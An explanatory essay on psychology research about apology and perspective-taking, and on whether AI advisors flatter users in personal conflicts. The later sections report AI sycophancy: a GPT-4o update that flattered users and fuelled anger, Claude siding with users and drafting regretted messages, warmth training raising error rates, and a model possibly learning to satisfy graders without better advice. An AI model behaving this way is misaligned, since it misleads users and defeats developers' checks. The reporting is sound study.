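People often fail to apologise even when they know they have hurt someone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why 'Sorry' Seems to Be the Hardest Word*, Schumann identifies three main barriers: people may care too little about the other person or the relationship, feel that apologising threatens their self-image, or doubt that it will do any good.

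An advisor can't do much about the first barrier, and wording the apology better won't help. A user who no longer cares whether their sister speaks to them needs to decide what they want from her before deciding what to write.

The third barrier is partly a factual belief, so information can help. "She'll only ignore it" may be true of this sister, but people tend to be too pessimistic about apologising. In 2014 Joost Leunissen and colleagues found that people expected apologising to be more unpleasant than those who actually apologised found it. An assistant can share this finding without telling users they were wrong.

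The second barrier matters most to the dispute between validation and challenge. People like to think of themselves as decent, and "I let you down" is evidence against it. Leunissen (2021) explains that hurting someone can threaten this positive self-view, and people may try to protect it by not apologising.

People can also benefit from refusing to apologise. *Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, 2013) reports two experiments on this. In the first, participants remembered upsetting someone and then apologising, refusing to apologise or doing neither. Those memories differ in more than the apology, because people probably refuse most often when they think they were in the right. So in the second experiment, all participants recalled an offence, and the researchers then had them write an email of apology, an email refusing to apologise, or nothing.

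Refusing to apologise gave people a greater sense of power and control and made them feel truer to their values. Both feelings were associated with higher self-esteem. "When you refuse to apologize, it actually makes you feel more empowered," Okimoto said in GBH's *Why Not Apologizing Makes You Feel Better* (2013).

Apologising felt good too, which headlines about this research tend to leave out. Scientific American's *The Advantages of Not Saying You Are Sorry* reports that in both experiments, people who apologised and people who refused each felt better about themselves or more in control than people who did nothing. In the first experiment, refusers had an advantage over apologisers only in their sense of power. But IOL's *Why people don't say sorry* reports that refusers also had higher self-esteem than apologisers. The researchers measured these feelings immediately afterwards and never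 asked the people who received the apology or refusal.

This finding is a reason for an AI advisor to be wary of user ratings. A user who gets help with "I'm not going to apologise for having a job" will probably feel stronger for a while and think well of the assistant. The finding can also help the assistant advise the user with the silent sister. That user has done nothing for three weeks, and doing nothing was the worst option for self-regard in Okimoto's experiments, so apologising may well feel better than continuing to do nothing.

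### Writing about a value before apologising

If admitting fault is hard because it threatens people's self-image, it should be easier once they feel secure about themselves. Self-affirmation, which means reflecting on one's important values, is based on this idea. Sherman, Gibbs and Binning explain that people mainly want to feel adequate overall, and can tolerate a particular threat as long as they still do. In a typical exercise, people choose their most important value, such as friendship or creativity, and write for a few minutes about why it matters to them.

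Schumann tested the idea on apologies in two studies, randomly assigning participants to a values exercise or a neutral one. Participants then recalled an unresolved conflict in which they had been the offender, and wrote what they would say to the person they had harmed. Independent observers checked each message for eight elements of an apology (Lewicki's six, plus a separate acknowledgement of the harm and a plain admission of wrongdoing). They also looked for four kinds of defence: justifying the act, making excuses, playing down the harm and blaming the other person.

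In both studies, people who had affirmed a value included more of the eight elements and used fewer of the defences. Mood didn't explain the difference. In the second study, the exercise also worked when people did it after recalling the offence. That matters for a chatbot because its users already have the quarrel in mind when they start typing.

Schumann's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say whether affirmation changes an apology slightly or a lot. Participants also wrote what they would say but did not send it. They had to choose a conflict that was still unresolved, so many had presumably been avoiding the apology for some time and might not have delivered even a good one.

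Later tests have been less encouraging. *A Self-Affirmation Intervention For Responsible Parties in Restorative Justice* (Gehman, 2025) studied 116 offenders who had agreed to make amends through a contract, for example by doing something for the community. Half wrote about their values for ten minutes and half about a neutral topic. Those who wrote about their values reported more understanding of other people's feelings and felt readier to carry out the contract. But they didn't take more responsibility for what they had done, and four months later they were no more likely to have completed the contract.

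*Affirming Yourself as Imagined Offender*, a master's thesis (Smeenk, 2022), found that affirmation did not make people more willing to apologise. In the experiment, 105 people wrote about either a core value (the affirmation) or a favourite landscape, then watched a 360° video of an imagined offence from the victim's position. Taking that position may have affected both groups so strongly that affirmation could add little, or people may not feel very threatened by an offence they never committed.

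Two related findings are more favourable. In *Evidence That Self-Affirmation Reduces Relational Aggression*, 503 adolescents received a message against hurting people through their relationships, for instance by spreading rumours or leaving someone out. Those who also did a self-affirmation task became less aggressive in this way than those who didn't. Vazeou Nieuwenhuis (2018) links self-compassion, or being understanding about one's own failures, with constructive responses to them, and people who forgive themselves easily apparently still apologise.

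Affirmation probably makes people less defensive and more sympathetic for a while. The evidence that it improves their apologies comes mainly from Schumann's two studies, and the only trial covered here that followed people for months found no change in their behaviour.

### Affirming the person without endorsing the act

Cheng's team and Schumann's affirmed different things, which would explain why their results seem to clash. In Cheng's study, people became less willing to make amends after an agreeing chatbot told them that what they had done was justified, and someone who has done nothing wrong has nothing to apologise for. Schumann's participants thought about a value of their own, and nobody told them that the offence was fine, so they still had something to apologise for but found it easier to admit.

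So affirming a person may make them more likely to apologise, while affirming what they did may make them less likely to. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which directly compared how the two kinds of affirmation affect apologies.

If the inference is right, the user needs both validation and challenge. They need to feel secure enough to look at the missed dinner, and someone has to make sure they do. Schumann did this by asking people to recall a conflict in which they were the offender, but a user who asks "She's being dramatic, right?" has had no such instruction.

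An assistant shouldn't do the first part with a compliment, such as "You're obviously a caring person." Schumann's participants chose the value themselves and explained why it mattered. An assistant that has read only a couple of sentences from the user has no grounds for praise, and unfounded praise is also social sycophancy.

Praising someone for the quality in question could backfire. In a 1997 experiment, Hart Blanton and colleagues had students write an essay against services for disabled people, then told some of them that a personality test showed they were compassionate. Those students justified the essay more, while students praised for creativity justified it less. Similarly, a user who has just been told they are a devoted relative may find it harder to admit that they forgot to ring. Smeenk's exploratory results point the other way, in favour of reflecting on moral values such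 as respect or trust, so it is still unclear which values are best to affirm.

It seems safer for the assistant to ask than to praise. Crocker, Niiya and Mischkowski (2008), in *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, suggest that values exercises work by making people feel more loving and connected to others, and not only by making them feel better about themselves. Gehman's trial fits this: the gain in empathy went along with a sense of connection, and not with participants' view of their own integrity. For the user who missed the dinner, the question could therefore be about the sister:

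> "Three weeks of silence is a long time. Leaving the dinner aside for a moment, what would you miss most if the two of you stayed like this?"

If the user answers, "She's the only one who gets our family's jokes", the assistant can go back to the dinner: "Then it may be worth saying sorry for the part that was yours. When did she find out you weren't coming?" The user has said why the sister matters without the assistant approving of anything. But one question is much less than ten minutes of writing, so it may help less.

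The assistant should also be sure that the user has something to apologise for. The woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her phone was already too willing to take the blame, and making it easier for her to apologise would do harm.

### When an AI writes the apology

Many users would rather have the assistant write the apology. The assistant can easily include all eight elements and none of the defences, but people judge an apology partly by how much effort they think went into writing it.

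Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 people to imagine receiving a message from John, a friend they had organised a neighbourhood event with. Some saw a note that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". Everyone then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message | Warmth without the note | Warmth with the note |
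|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The note lowered John's rating by more than a point when he apologised, but made no reliable difference when he blamed the reader or bragged. GPT-4 wrote all of the messages, with or without the note, so the quality of the text did not cause the drop.

Khadpe and colleagues think that readers learn less about the sender from a message that an AI helped to write. If readers simply disliked people who use AI, John's ratings should have fallen for every kind of message, and they did not. The researchers had tested their explanation more directly with another 119 people, who rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. For an apology without the note, the warm person's share of the two ratings was 0.75. With the note it was 0.50, so readers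 thought a cold person was as likely to send it as a warm one. Half of the reasons people gave for John's use of AI were that he needed help finding the words, and only a few were about bad character.

Other studies have found the same penalty. Glikson and Asscher's *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* reports three studies of an imagined conflict at work. People found apologies written with AI less authentic and were less inclined to forgive, though the effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. However, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people thought less of messages whether AI had helped write them or had written them entirely. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, ran five studies with 3,649 British participants. According to the University of Guelph,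 people judged others harshly for using AI to write a love letter or an apology, but tolerated it for code and schedules.

All of this depends on the reader knowing that a chatbot wrote the message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email written by ChatGPT. Participants who were told that the sender had written it rated the sender much more highly than those told that a chatbot had (a difference of 1.69 standard deviations). Those told nothing about the email's origin rated the sender as highly as the first group did. Even readers told that a chatbot might have written it judged the sender as if the chance were only about 19%. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

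*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a second experiment with 654 people, which included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Readers who knew about the AI thought the sender had put in less effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two judgments accounted for the whole penalty.

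On these figures, an apology written by AI would usually work if the user kept quiet about it, at least with a stranger. The sister knows how the user writes, however, and may notice seven flawless sentences from someone who normally sends her very short messages. If she asks, the user must either admit using AI or lie to her while apologising. Even if she never found out, she would have a fair complaint, because she would be giving the user credit for thought they hadn't put in.

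### A weak apology and a better one

The assistant can still be useful if it gets the user to do the thinking. It might ask what the user had told the sister, when she found out they weren't coming and what they would like to do for her now. Suppose the user replies, "I'd promised to come. I only texted the next morning, and Mum says she kept my place till nine." The user's own first attempt at an apology reads:

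> "I'm sorry you were upset about the dinner. My boss kept me late, work has to come first, and it was only one evening. I'd have explained if you'd answered my messages."

With the assistant's questions in mind, the user could write this instead:

> "I'm sorry I missed your birthday dinner. I'd promised to come and I let you down. Mum told me you kept my place till nine, and I hate that you spent the evening waiting for me. I was stuck at work, but I could have rung and I didn't. That was wrong. Next time I'll tell you as soon as I know. Can I take you out this week, wherever you like?"

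| Part of the apology | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Remorse | "I'm sorry you were upset", which regrets her reaction | "I'm sorry I missed your birthday dinner" |
| Responsibility | "Work has to come first", a justification | "I'd promised to come and I let you down" |
| Explanation | "My boss kept me late", an excuse | "I was stuck at work, but I could have rung and I didn't" |
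| Acknowledging the harm | "It was only one evening", which plays it down | "You kept my place till nine" |
| Repair | "If you'd answered my messages", which blames her | "Can I take you out this week" |

The second attempt also includes an admission of wrongdoing ("That was wrong") and a promise. It leaves out only the request for forgiveness, which mattered least in Lewicki's experiments. A sister who hasn't replied for three weeks may not be ready to forgive, and asking her to would give her one more thing to do for the user.

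The best line is about the place at the table, which the assistant couldn't have written without the user. When a user supplies no such detail, the assistant should leave a gap and say what belongs there, because an invented detail would be false and the sister would know it. It should also ask whether the user really thinks not ringing was wrong. If they don't, they can still truthfully say they are sorry she waited.

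The user can then put the message into their own words or, better, say it aloud. In *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar recommends calling, leaving a voicemail or talking in person to anyone who wants to sound heartfelt. If the sister doesn't pick up, she can listen to a voicemail when she is ready.

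## Whether considering the other person's view helps

The detail about the place at the table improved the apology because the user had learned something about the sister's evening. Users who know less might benefit if the assistant asked, "How might she see it?" Asking this is appealing, especially since the agreeing chatbot in Cheng's live chats seldom mentioned the other person's view.

Perspective-taking is the psychological term for imagining how someone else sees a situation. It might help a user in a conflict with a sister understand her better or treat her better, but one can happen without the other. For example, the user might wrongly guess that she is heartbroken and send her a kind message, or work out exactly what hurts her and use it in their next argument.

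### Imagining a view and asking for it

Most people expect perspective-taking to help them judge others more accurately. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people and asked who would do better at them. About 68% chose people who had tried to imagine the other person's perspective.

The team's 25 experiments did not support this. Participants read emotions from faces, told real smiles from fake ones, judged whether somebody was lying and predicted what their partners would like. Across all the experiments, participants asked to imagine the other person's view were slightly less accurate (by 0.23 standard deviations) than those who were not. They often relied less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

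In the last experiment, the researchers compared imagining a partner's view with asking about it, which they call perspective-getting. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

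| What the predictor did | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half of the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would produce about three exact predictions, and the people who imagined their partner's day did little better than that. They made fewer exact predictions than the first group, but that difference could be due to chance. Their predictions were also further off on average than the first group's, and that difference was statistically reliable.

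Everyone greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and people who had asked for the other person's view were not much more confident than people who had only imagined it. So when a user says, "I know exactly what she's thinking", the assistant learns very little about whether the user is right. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read each other's minds, also recommends asking directly as the most widely effective method.

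Despite these experiments, asking "How might she see it?" may still help. Eyal and colleagues point out that even the participants without special instructions were already trying to predict another person's views. A user drafting a furious message, by contrast, may not be thinking about the sister's view at all. The question could remind that user of something they already know, such as having promised to come, though it can't provide missing facts, such as how long she waited.

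Asking improved predictions only for the statements the couples had discussed, which were ordinary survey items that people had little reason to lie about. A sister who is still angry, however, may say "I'm fine", or may not fully understand why she is so upset. Even so, her answer would give the user new information that another guess could not.

### Looking at the quarrel as an outsider

In some exercises, people imagine an outsider's view of the conflict instead of the other person's. This doesn't require them to guess correctly what the other person feels, and there is better evidence that it helps.

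*A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel et al., 2013) followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second round on, they also wrote a factual summary of their most significant recent disagreement.

In the second year, half of the couples did an extra seven-minute writing task three times. They first considered how "a neutral third party who wants the best for all involved" would see the disagreement, and what good that person might find in it. Then they wrote about what makes this view hard to take during an argument, and how they could manage to take it over the next four months. The researchers emailed them reminders between sessions.

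Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year, it stopped falling among couples who did the exercise but kept falling among the others. By the end of that year, the estimated benefit was about 0.15 standard deviations on the overall measure, or roughly a fifth of a point for satisfaction and a third of a point for love on seven-point scales. The exercise had no reliable benefit for commitment.

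The effect is small, but the exercise takes only 21 minutes. Couples who did the exercise also became less distressed about their conflicts over time, which may explain the benefit. However, the other couples had no extra writing task, so some of the effect may have come from spending more time on the disagreement or from the reminders. Wanting the best for everyone may also matter more than being neutral.

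Both spouses did the exercise in the study by Finkel and colleagues, who say they don't know whether it would work if only one did. This is the biggest uncertainty for an AI advisor. The couples were also not in treatment, and the exercise kept their marriages from getting worse but didn't improve them. In the Amanda trial, people who did a similar exercise alone improved, though the trial had no untreated group for comparison.

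An outsider's view may help because people tend to think more sensibly about other people's troubles than about their own. Grossmann and Kross tested this in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), using three experiments with 693 participants. In the first, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had slept with a close friend or that this had happened to their best friend. They then answered questions about what the researchers call wise reasoning: recognising what one doesn't know, looking for compromise, considering other people's views and seeing several ways events could unfold.

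Students who thought about a friend's relationship scored about one standard deviation higher on wise reasoning than those who thought about their own. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the first group would outscore one from the second about 79% of the time.

In the next two experiments, some participants practised self-distancing, or thinking about their own situation as if it were somebody else's. They asked themselves why they felt as they did, using their own name and "he" or "she", while others used "I" and "me". Among 120 students, self-distancing closed the gap between how wisely they reasoned about their own problems and about a friend's. Among 469 older and younger adults who imagined a betrayal by a friend or relative, it narrowed the gap but may not have closed it. The adults over 60 reasoned no more wisely about these problems than those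 under 40.

An assistant could use this finding without asking users to write about themselves in the third person. It could ask the user who missed the dinner, "If a friend told you this story about her own sister, what would you want to know before you took her side?" The question also encourages the user to notice what is missing from their account.

But the events in these experiments were imaginary, and participants partly rated their own reasoning, for example by saying how important compromise was to them. One experiment scored participants as wiser if they put the relationship ahead of their own interests after a partner's affair. Many sensible people would disagree, and putting the relationship first would be dangerous advice for someone with an abusive partner.

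### When thinking about the other side makes people more selfish

Neither of those studies measured how people treated the other person. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) did so in a series of experiments on how people divide something everybody wants. It found that considering other people's views can make people behave worse.

The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes an experiment involving a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of good chocolate chips. Some participants considered only how much it would be fair for them to take, while others first considered what would be fair for everyone else. Those who had thought about the others said a smaller share would be fair for themselves than the first group did, but then took more than that group.

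The researchers suggest that people who think about their rivals expect them to be greedy, and so take more to protect themselves. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating. *From Glue to Gasoline* reports a similar pattern with dishonesty, in which considering a competitor's view led people to behave unethically so that others could not exploit them.

Both sisters would presumably be better off speaking again, so their quarrel over a missed birthday dinner isn't a contest. Other family quarrels, such as who gets their late mother's house or where the children spend Christmas, are more like the contest over the chocolate chips. In those, asking "How might your brother see it?" may lead a user to think, "He'll try to get everything, so I'd better call a lawyer first." It would be safer for the assistant to ask what the brother has said he wants.

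Thinking about the other person's efforts can also cause resentment in a cooperative relationship. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argue that it may highlight how little the others have done for people who believe they have done more. An advisor might suggest the exercise for the sake of fairness, since spouses tend to claim credit for more than their share of the housework, but a user who has organised every family birthday for ten years may come away angrier, perhaps with good reason.

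A user who tries to imagine the sister's view may also just repeat their own complaint. Asked how she sees the dinner, they might answer, "She loves having something to hold over me," which is another way of saying "she's being dramatic." The assistant should treat this answer as a guess and ask what she said or did that suggested it.

### When an AI hears from both people

When both people can talk to the AI, it doesn't have to rely on one of them to imagine the other's view. In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a couple look back together at an argument they had by text message.

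The system turns the messages into a short scene with two pixel-art figures. A language model reads the conversation and brief notes from both partners, then guesses what each was thinking and puts the guesses in thought bubbles. Each partner privately corrects the guesses about themselves, then edits the guesses about the other. They watch the scene together only after both have finished, and see how each had read the other. Afterwards, cards show them where one partner's account of a feeling differs from the other's interpretation.

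Ten couples, mostly in their late teens and twenties, used it to revisit a real argument that was more than a week old. The researchers excluded relationships with partner violence. After an hour-long session, participants' median confidence that they understood their partner rose from 4.17 to 5.33 out of 7, and their median empathic concern rose from 5.83 to 6.33. Their tendency to take the other's perspective (5.00 to 5.75) and their willingness to engage with the conflict (5.00 to 6.12) also rose, but both changes could be due to chance.

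One woman discovered that she had misread her partner's message "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, when her partner had wanted only a short pause before they carried on talking. She could not reliably have worked that out by imagining her partner's view. But even with a better understanding of the argument, she expected to act the same way next time.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the couples gained more from the system than they would have from an hour of talking. The researchers also measured confidence rather than accuracy, and the experiment with the opinion statements shows that the two are only weakly connected. In this study, though, each person had seen the other's own account, so at least some of the added confidence was probably justified.

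Participants changed or rejected 50 of the model's 142 guesses (35%) about what they themselves thought and felt, even though the model had the full exchange of messages and notes from both partners. An assistant usually knows far less about the other person in a user's conflict. The true error rate may be higher, because people sometimes accept a plausible suggestion to save effort.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI that intervenes during an argument. Their 164 participants each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, always played by GPT-4o, said the wrong jersey had arrived, and the seller said the buyer had misread the listing. They had posted bad reviews of each other. Participants had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

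| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI did seem to calm the sellers. Negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before it stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and didn't fall reliably in the other two groups. The AI also proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them find better deals than the human mediators did, but the evidence was borderline.

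The results are weak evidence about how AI compares with a trained mediator, or about quarrels between two people who know each other. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings fairly well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. Both kinds of mediator could also see what each side had said it cared about most. An AI advisor that hears only from the user can't propose a good trade-off with the sister until somebody finds out what she wants.

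Some mediators speak to each party alone before bringing them together, which is closer to an AI advisor's position. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students spent eight to ten minutes preparing for a simulated conflict with a roommate, with either an AI or a human mediator. One of the main measures was how prepared they felt to understand the other person. A student can feel well prepared and still be wrong about the roommate, so an AI that does well on this measure may only make people more confident.

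### Telling, imagining and asking

An assistant can bring the sister's view into the conversation in three ways. It can tell the user what she felt, ask the user to imagine it, or help the user ask her. If it tells the user, the reply might be:

> "She's hurt. When you didn't turn up, she felt that your job matters more to you than she does. She's gone quiet because she wants you to make the first move."

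Many users want a reply like this. When Zhang, He and colleagues surveyed young adults about using AI after a conflict with a partner, 56% of those who had used it said they did so to infer their partner's actions or thoughts. The reply may be right, but it presents three guesses as facts. If the sister is actually upset about a remark the user made at Easter, an apology based on this reply won't address it and may show her that the user still hasn't noticed.

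A user may also rely too much on the assistant's interpretation of the other person's view or dismiss it too easily. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) tested an AI that spoke on behalf of an absent social group. Some participants let the AI do the perspective-taking for them. One said their preconceptions had softened only a little because it was "an AI, not the actual person".

An assistant that asks the user to imagine the sister's view might write:

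> "Put yourself in her place for a moment. It's eight o'clock, everyone else has sat down and your chair is empty. How do you think she felt?"

Asking the user to imagine the other person's view makes the user do the thinking, and it could soften a user who had forgotten that anyone was waiting. But it invites a guess, and the user may feel surer of that guess after dwelling on it. Describing an empty chair that nobody has mentioned also suggests an answer. A better question would be "What had you told her by eight o'clock?" The user knows the answer, and it shows whether she was waiting or had known all day that the user wasn't coming.

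To help the user ask, the assistant might write:

> "I can't tell how she sees it, and you may be guessing too. You could send her this: 'I keep thinking about your birthday. I'd like to hear how it was for you, and I won't argue.' If she answers, you could let her finish before you explain about work."

The evidence favours this reply if the aim is to understand the sister, because it's the only one of the three that can bring in information neither the user nor the assistant has. It's less certain that asking would also make the user treat her better, because nobody has compared these three replies in a real quarrel. How the user asks also matters a lot, since the sister would probably hear "Why are you ignoring me?" as an accusation.

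Considering an outsider's view may be most useful after the other person has replied. Suppose she writes, "It wasn't the dinner. You did the same at Easter and you didn't even notice." The user now knows more about why she is upset, but also has a new reason to be defensive. Before the user answers, the assistant could ask, "How would someone who loves you both read that message?" The user might see that she has been hurt for longer than they realised, and ask about Easter before defending themselves.

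If she doesn't reply, the assistant shouldn't help the user send the same question every evening, because that would put pressure on someone who may want to be left alone for a while. The user can still apologise for not ringing, because they know they left her waiting even if they don't know exactly how she felt.

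## Whether AI models can challenge users well, and whether users accept it

An AI model doesn't risk a friendship when it tells users they may be wrong. But companies train their models partly on which responses users approve of, and users often approve of responses that agree with them. So even a company that wants its assistant to answer "I can't tell whether she's being dramatic" may find it hard to build one that does.

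### How users' approval enters training

After a model's initial training, developers adjust how it replies, commonly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can combine signals such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If users like hearing that they were right, training can make the model tell them so more often, without anyone intending it.

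An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 seems to have had this effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive action matter more than flattery when someone is about to send a furious message to a sister.

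OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results were good, none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision. Its account of the causes was an early assessment, so the ratings may have contributed less than the other changes.

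*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who click a rating button under a reply judge it before acting on it, and they may change their minds later.

### What users rate highly and what they regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a change in real conversations. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs,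 appeared in 0.076% of all conversations.

In some of the risky conversations, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they got and rarely objected to them.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But the share was much smaller for conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Some users had sent messages Claude drafted, and a typical remark, as the researchers paraphrased it, was "it wasn't me".

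If an AI drafts an angry message to a user's sister, the user may give it a thumbs-up before the sister has read it. Developers might get a better signal by asking for the rating a week later, but not always. People who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average, and a user who has wrongly concluded that their sister is manipulative may still be grateful to the AI a week later.

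These comparisons can't show how the same people would have rated a franker reply, and only some users rate conversations. The researchers detected regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because they could detect a case only if the user returned to the same chat and mentioned the problem.

Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to score replies by predicting which ones people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one by generating 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selecting those it rated highest. The selection hardly changed the share of replies that risked taking over users' judgment, so the model's ratings did little to favor or penalize such replies.

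That test rated a direct answer to a moral question as risky, and refusing or turning the question back to the user as safe, so a model could earn an excellent score by being evasive. For example, "That was unkind, and I'd apologise" would score worse than "Only you can decide", even when the user has asked for an honest opinion.

### Whether training for warmth weakens judgment

A good reply to someone in a quarrel is often warm and honest, but training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories.

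The warm versions made more mistakes, and the gap was wider when users were sad or stated a wrong belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Across the four sets of plain questions, the average increase ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points, which is less than the 10 to 30 points reported in the article's abstract.

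The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so such tests might not reveal the problem.

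One possible explanation is that warm human writing often avoids contradiction, so a model that learns to be warm also learns not to contradict. Training a model to validate feelings first, with harmless sentences like "It's hard when a sister goes quiet," might therefore also make it more likely to agree when the user calls the sister dramatic.

That is an inference, because the questions had checkable answers, which quarrels usually lack. Ibrahim and colleagues do mention early evidence that warm models also affirmed users too much when giving personal advice. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. They suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but don't yet know whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

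### Anthropic's attempt to make Claude less agreeable

In its study of personal guidance, published in April 2026, Anthropic also measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations but 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

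By these figures, conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The sycophancy rate across the other domains was roughly 7%.

Anthropic attributes Claude's sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. Users objected to what Claude had said in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in conversations on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without.

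But pushback can explain only a little of the roughly 18-point gap if it has the same effect in every domain. If pushback raises the sycophancy rate by nine points, then six percentage points more pushback would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a point. The published percentages imply an overall rate nearer 10% than 9%, but that discrepancy is too small to matter here. Most of the difference probably comes from the one-sided accounts themselves, and many users seem to get agreement without having to insist on it.

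To train newer models, the company took the following steps:

1. It identified how users push back in real conversations, for instance by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It built invented relationship conversations around these patterns.
3. It had Claude write two replies to each.
4. It had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed Claude's constitution.

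Suppose Claude has said it can't tell whether a user's sister is being dramatic, and the user answers, "You don't get it, she's been like this since we were kids", then lists six old grievances. Claude could give in and agree that the sister is being dramatic, or it could say that the grievances explain the hurt but not the silence. A grader comparing these replies should prefer the second, and training can then make such replies more likely.

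Anthropic tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new model received the first part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, then had to continue. This makes it harder to stop being sycophantic, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

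Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in the other domains, and a second new model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

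The halved rate was measured on conversations chosen for being difficult, so it doesn't mean the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. If the company chose some of those conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the comparison was also somewhat biased against Opus 4.6, because a model tends to do better on a second attempt at cases it failed.

Anthropic acknowledges that its graders may misclassify conversations, although staff checked a small number by hand. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models. It also doesn't know what users did afterwards. Claude models graded both the training and the test, so if they miss the same problems, a model could learn to score well without giving better advice.

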